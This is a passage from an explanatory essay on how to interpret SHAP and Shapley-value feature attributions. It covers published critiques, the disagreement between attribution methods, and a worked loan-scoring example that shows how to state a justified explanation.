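The study also checked whether common numerical tests of explanations predict what people think of the explanations. None of the tests was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrate on a few features, which many researchers assume are easier to use, tended to go with lower confidence.

It is unsurprising that SHAP values did not improve accuracy. They show why a model's risk score is above or below average, but an analyst needs to know whether the score is right. If a model has learned a false pattern, its SHAP values describe that pattern. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Weerts and colleagues, who also found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

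### When the methods disagree

Someone who tries several methods may also get conflicting explanations. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, 2022), 84% of the participants had encountered such conflicts in their daily work. Krishna and colleagues hope for measures that would help people tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones.

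Such measures would be useful when one of the methods is badly estimated, but many disagreements arise because the methods compute different quantities. For example, applicant A's income has a slope of 0 and a SHAP value of 1, and both values are exact.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree more closely, with the amount of disagreement adjustable. This could spare engineers some confusion. But the agreement would be a property of the new model, and a reader would still need to know what each number means.

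### When a statistic has an interpretation

Bordt and colleagues argue that the field has neglected the question of what feature scores mean. People start with intuitive questions, such as which features were important or whether to trust a prediction, but a feature score is a mathematical object. Bordt and colleagues say it has an *interpretation* if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relation between the two is clear.

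A model's error rate on new data has an interpretation because we can use it to estimate how often to expect a mistake. The smallest change to an application that would turn a rejection into an approval also has one. We can use each to answer a recognisable question, and we can say which questions remain unanswered. For example, the smallest change for one applicant may not work for another.

Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an intuitive concept, because the concept has no exact definition to compare the formula with. Bordt and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that come close to a proof.

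One is *convergence*, where several people formalise a concept in different ways and their definitions turn out to be equivalent. In the 1930s, mathematicians defined computable functions in three ways, using Turing machines, the lambda calculus and general recursive functions. All three definitions cover the same functions, which is strong evidence that they capture the concept people had in mind.

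The other is *derivation*, in which we list requirements that any formalisation of the concept should meet, then prove that only one formalisation meets them. The standard example is Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from requirements on how strongly a rational person should believe a statement given some evidence.

Different methods give very different answers about which features were important, so Bordt and colleagues conclude that they cannot all formalise the same concept. Agreement between methods therefore cannot be used to argue that the scores measure "importance", but individual scores may still have a clear interpretation. The mean and the median of a set of incomes can also differ widely, and both have a clear meaning because nobody expects them to measure the same thing. A gradient similarly formalises how fast the output responds to a small change in one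 input, but it has no clear relation to importance in general.

Even a clear interpretation doesn't prevent mistakes. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as observed if the null hypothesis is true. Scientists often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, although statisticians have warned against this for decades. Bordt and colleagues expect more mistakes with feature scores, which are more complicated and often have no agreed interpretation. Their examples include taking a score of zero to mean that a feature is irrelevant or, for a protected characteristic, that the model is fair.

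Bordt and colleagues recommend that researchers state which specific questions a method answers. If a measure of the property they care about already exists, people should use it. For example, we can compare a lender's approval rates for men and women directly to find out whether they differ. Bordt and colleagues also doubt that benchmarks can supply an interpretation. In the same way, nobody would run a competition on a collection of datasets to find out whether the mean or the median is the better summary.

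### Deriving importance from the Shapley axioms

Reading the Shapley value as importance requires at least three assumptions beyond Shapley's axioms. The value looks like a good candidate for an argument by derivation, since exactly one rule satisfies those axioms. But unlike Cox's requirements, which concern the concept of belief itself, the axioms concern how to divide a total among players in a game that someone has already specified.

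We have to assume that we are dividing the right total. We can use the same axioms to divide A's 2.5 points above the average, the variance of all the scores, or the model's gain in accuracy. The axioms apply equally well to all three, so they give no reason to prefer one.

We also have to assume the value function is right, since the axioms hold whether A's second income record gets 0 (independent draws) or 0.5 (conditional draws).

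Finally, we have to assume that importance is something to be divided at all. A gets the two-point bonus only because A has both a job and savings, and would lose all of it without either one. We could reasonably say that each is responsible for two points, but efficiency requires the shares to add up to the bonus, and these add up to four. That requirement is sensible for sharing out money, which can only be spent once, but it is less obvious that responsibility for an outcome works the same way.

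Other lists of requirements lead to other measures. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe one by Verdinelli and Wasserman for the importance of features in predicting an outcome:

- A feature has zero importance exactly when the best prediction does not depend on it.
- Its importance does not change if we remove the correlation between it and the other features.
- In a linear model, its importance is the square of its coefficient.

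In the earlier example, two features have a correlation of 0.6 and the outcome is a multiple of the first. The second feature has zero importance under this list, but the Shapley axioms, applied to predictive accuracy with conditional draws, give it 18% of the total. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reject the second requirement as a general rule. They call importance inherently subjective and recommend defining the target quantity for a stated purpose before choosing an estimation method.

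Once we have chosen a value function and accepted the axioms, the Shapley value is the only way to divide a particular total additively among the features. This uniqueness theorem does not support the further claim that a feature's share of the total is its importance.

### The mathematical objections

Kumar and colleagues go further and argue that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance, partly because of a dilemma about the value function.

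With conditional draws, an exact calculation requires a separate distribution for each of the 2^d sets of features, and analysts have to approximate these distributions with further modelling. They also have to decide which features count as players. Adding an exact copy of one feature can change another feature's SHAP value, even if the model's output stays the same for every real input. Suppose the lender keeps a second record of savings. Learning that A has a job adds 0.5 to the expected score if we don't know A's savings, and 1 if we do.

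| | Job comes before any savings record | Value of the job | Value of all savings records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One savings record | in 1/2 of orders | 0.5·(1/2) + 1·(1/2) = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Two savings records | in 1/3 of orders | 0.5·(1/3) + 1·(2/3) = 0.83 | 0.67 |

The job feature gains credit because someone duplicated the savings column. Kumar and colleagues point out that this could affect a fairness audit. If a sensitive feature has a perfect proxy, two auditors who treat the proxy differently will report different numbers for the same model.

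Independent draws avoid this problem when the model ignores the copy, but they create inputs that cannot occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset to which an analyst has added a third feature, the product of the first two. In almost every independent draw, the third feature does not equal that product.

Asymmetric Shapley values are one proposed solution, because a copy of a feature gets a value of zero if it comes after the original, and the other values don't change. But the result depends on how much the analyst knows about the causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation.

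Their remaining mathematical objection, that the linearity axiom is hard to justify for models that are not additive, applies to every value function.

These objections are sound, but they don't all apply to every model. If the features are independent, conditional and independent draws give the same result, and if the model is additive, there are no interactions to split. In other cases, an analyst has to show that the problems are small or choose a different quantity.

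### What people want from an explanation

Kumar and colleagues also ask whether Shapley values serve the purposes people want explanations for. They take three purposes from the legal scholars Selbst and Barocas: respecting the person a decision affects, helping that person get a different result, and letting others judge whether the decision rule is acceptable.

For the first purpose, an explanation should resemble one that a person would find satisfying. Kumar and colleagues draw on a review by Miller, who found that people usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP values fit this form because they account for the difference between a score and the average score. But the average may be a strange thing to compare with. In the loan data, the average score is 4.5, but the only possible scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7.

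People also select a few causes instead of averaging over every possible comparison. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which beetles of one species grow unusually long wings if they have at least one of two mutations and live at a certain temperature. When asked why a beetle has long wings, people prefer to mention the temperature over either mutation, because the temperature is necessary and either mutation could be replaced by the other.

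We can compare this preference with the Shapley values, using as the baseline a beetle that has neither mutation and is at a different temperature. For a beetle with both mutations, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, so the ranking matches people's preference. For a beetle with only one mutation, the temperature and that mutation get 1/2 each, but according to Lipton, people would still prefer the temperature. The Shapley value for this comparison doesn't reflect that another mutation could have had the same effect.

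For the second purpose, a person needs to know what to change, which the sign of a SHAP value doesn't show. Kumar and colleagues add that choosing a desirable baseline doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the baseline is A, who scores 7, and an applicant with the same income but no job and no savings scores 5. The missing job and the missing savings each get −1. Finding a job would add nothing without the savings, although the applicant might conclude from the −1 that it would add a point. The effect of changing one feature alone is only one of the contributions that the Shapley value averages.

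For the third purpose, someone has to judge the model from the values. Kumar and colleagues cite Kaur and colleagues as evidence that data scientists often don't know what the values mean. They also cite Passi and Jackson, who observed a corporate data science team. In one meeting, managers decided that a model was useful as soon as they saw that its most important features matched their business intuitions. When some features did not match, a data scientist told them that models use complex mathematics to find things people may not know. If a feature list can count in a model's favour whether or not the list looks plausible, it does little to test the model.

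Even a reader who understands Shapley values may not be able to use them to evaluate a model. A developer might want to know whether someone made an error in processing a feature, whether the model relies on an accidental pattern, or whether it would be more accurate without a certain feature. Kumar and colleagues accept that SHAP values may suggest where to look, but they don't think the values directly answer any of these questions. They also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people predicted the output of a simple, visible model more accurately but were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

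### The case for a fair division

SHAP values are best defended as a fair division of a stated difference in the model's output, rather than as a measure of importance in general. They are a legitimate answer for someone who wants such a division.

Merrick and Taly, whose work Kumar and colleagues discuss, ask why A's score differs from the scores of particular reference applicants, rather than from an average score that no applicant has. The SHAP value of 1 for A's income is the average of 3, 1, 0 and 0 points, one figure for each income in the data. A reader who sees all four figures also learns that A's income gives no advantage over half of the applicants.

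Dividing interactions equally is a convention, but a reader can know and accept it. If two people can earn a bonus only together, they commonly split it equally, and nobody takes the split to mean that either could have earned half alone. The defence therefore requires the analyst to state what the total is, who is in the comparison and how the rule treats joint effects. Kumar and colleagues allow for such uses, since they advise against Shapley values except in narrow settings with a clear interpretation.

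The other part of the defence is that a number can be useful for a task even if it doesn't formalise any everyday concept. Researchers can test this directly. In the simulated gene search by Chen and colleagues, using conditional rather than independent SHAP values found more of the relevant genes when the model was a Lasso. This supports using them for similar searches, but gives no reason to expect that they will help a fraud analyst. In the study with 37 participants, they raised confidence without improving accuracy.

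### Explanations like those people give

Bordt and colleagues discuss the opposing view that an explanation of a model should resemble the explanations people give of their own behaviour. They say this view has influenced the field, although researchers rarely state it.

We often understand a person's decision by asking which factors they considered. Proponents of model explanations hope they can support trust and collaboration in the same way.

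Bordt and colleagues reply that the resemblance is superficial, because a person explaining a decision can respond to the listener's questions, while a SHAP value is the output of a fixed formula. They consider feature scores technical tools, useful mainly to people trained in statistics. The studies of readers suggest that general training is not enough, since Kaur and colleagues' participants already worked with machine learning.

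The opposing view has some support. Schuff and colleagues' participants interpreted a set of random colours using their own sense of what matters, so readers will probably treat a score like a person's reason whether or not its designers intended this. It makes sense, then, to present explanations in a form people handle well, with a clear comparison and only a few causes.

If a model relies on an accidental pattern, an explanation that resembles an expert's own reasoning will be false, because a correct one would show the pattern and look wrong to the expert. Organisations that judge the content of explanations by whether experts agree with it risk rejecting the ones that would have revealed a fault in the model.

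### A justified claim about applicant A

Suppose a loan officer wants to use A's SHAP values to explain why A scored 7. To justify the explanation, the officer needs a question, a quantity that answers it, a reference, a list of assumptions and a check on the model.

The question is why A scored higher than the lender's average applicant. It is about the formula and its inputs, not about whether A will repay the loan.

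The officer wants to know how the values in the input fields produced the score, and SHAP values with independent draws measure that. They are 1 for income, 0.75 each for the job and the savings, and 0 for the second income record.

The reference is the set of all applicants in the data. The officer has to state this, because a different reference can change the ranking. If the lender approves every applicant who scores at least 5, the officer might prefer to compare A with approved applicants only.

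| Compared with | Average score | Income | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 4.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Approved applicants | 5.56 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Income has the largest value in the first row and the smallest in the second. Nearly all approved applicants have incomes above the cap, so A's income hardly distinguishes A from them.

The officer must also assume that the data represent the intended population of applicants and that the software computed the values accurately. Independent draws pair A's income with second income records that don't match it, so the officer must assume that the model gives sensible outputs for these artificial applicants. The values of 0.75 also depend on dividing any joint effect equally.

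The officer can check some of this by changing A's inputs and running the model again.

| Change to A's inputs | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Income of 2, 4 or 6 | 4, 6 or 7 |
| No job | 5 |
| No savings | 5 |
| Neither job nor savings | 5 |
| Second income record of 2, 4 or 6 | 7 |

With A's job and savings, the four possible incomes give an average score of 6, and A's income gives a score 1 point above that. Without the job and savings, the four scores are 2, 4, 5 and 5, and the difference is again 1 point. The second income record has no effect on A's score. The job and the savings interact, because losing both lowers the score no more than losing one. This model has only 64 possible inputs, counting those with mismatched income records, so the officer could try them all. With a larger model, the officer would have to test a sample and allow for effects that the sample missed.

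The check also suggests a better way to report the result. Since income doesn't interact with the job or the savings, the officer can treat the job and savings as a pair. Their bonus is 2 points for A and 0.5 points on average, a difference of 1.5. No rule for splitting joint effects is necessary, and the officer can write:

"A scored 2.5 points more than the average applicant. Income accounts for 1 point of the difference, and having both a job and savings accounts for the other 1.5."

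This doesn't say that income was the most important feature, that more income would help, or that losing the job would cost 0.75 points.

If A asks what to protect, the officer needs the model's output after a change to A's inputs instead. This doesn't require a reference population, but the answer depends on what else changes. Losing the job alone would lower A's score to 5, but if A's income also fell to $40,000, the score would be 4.
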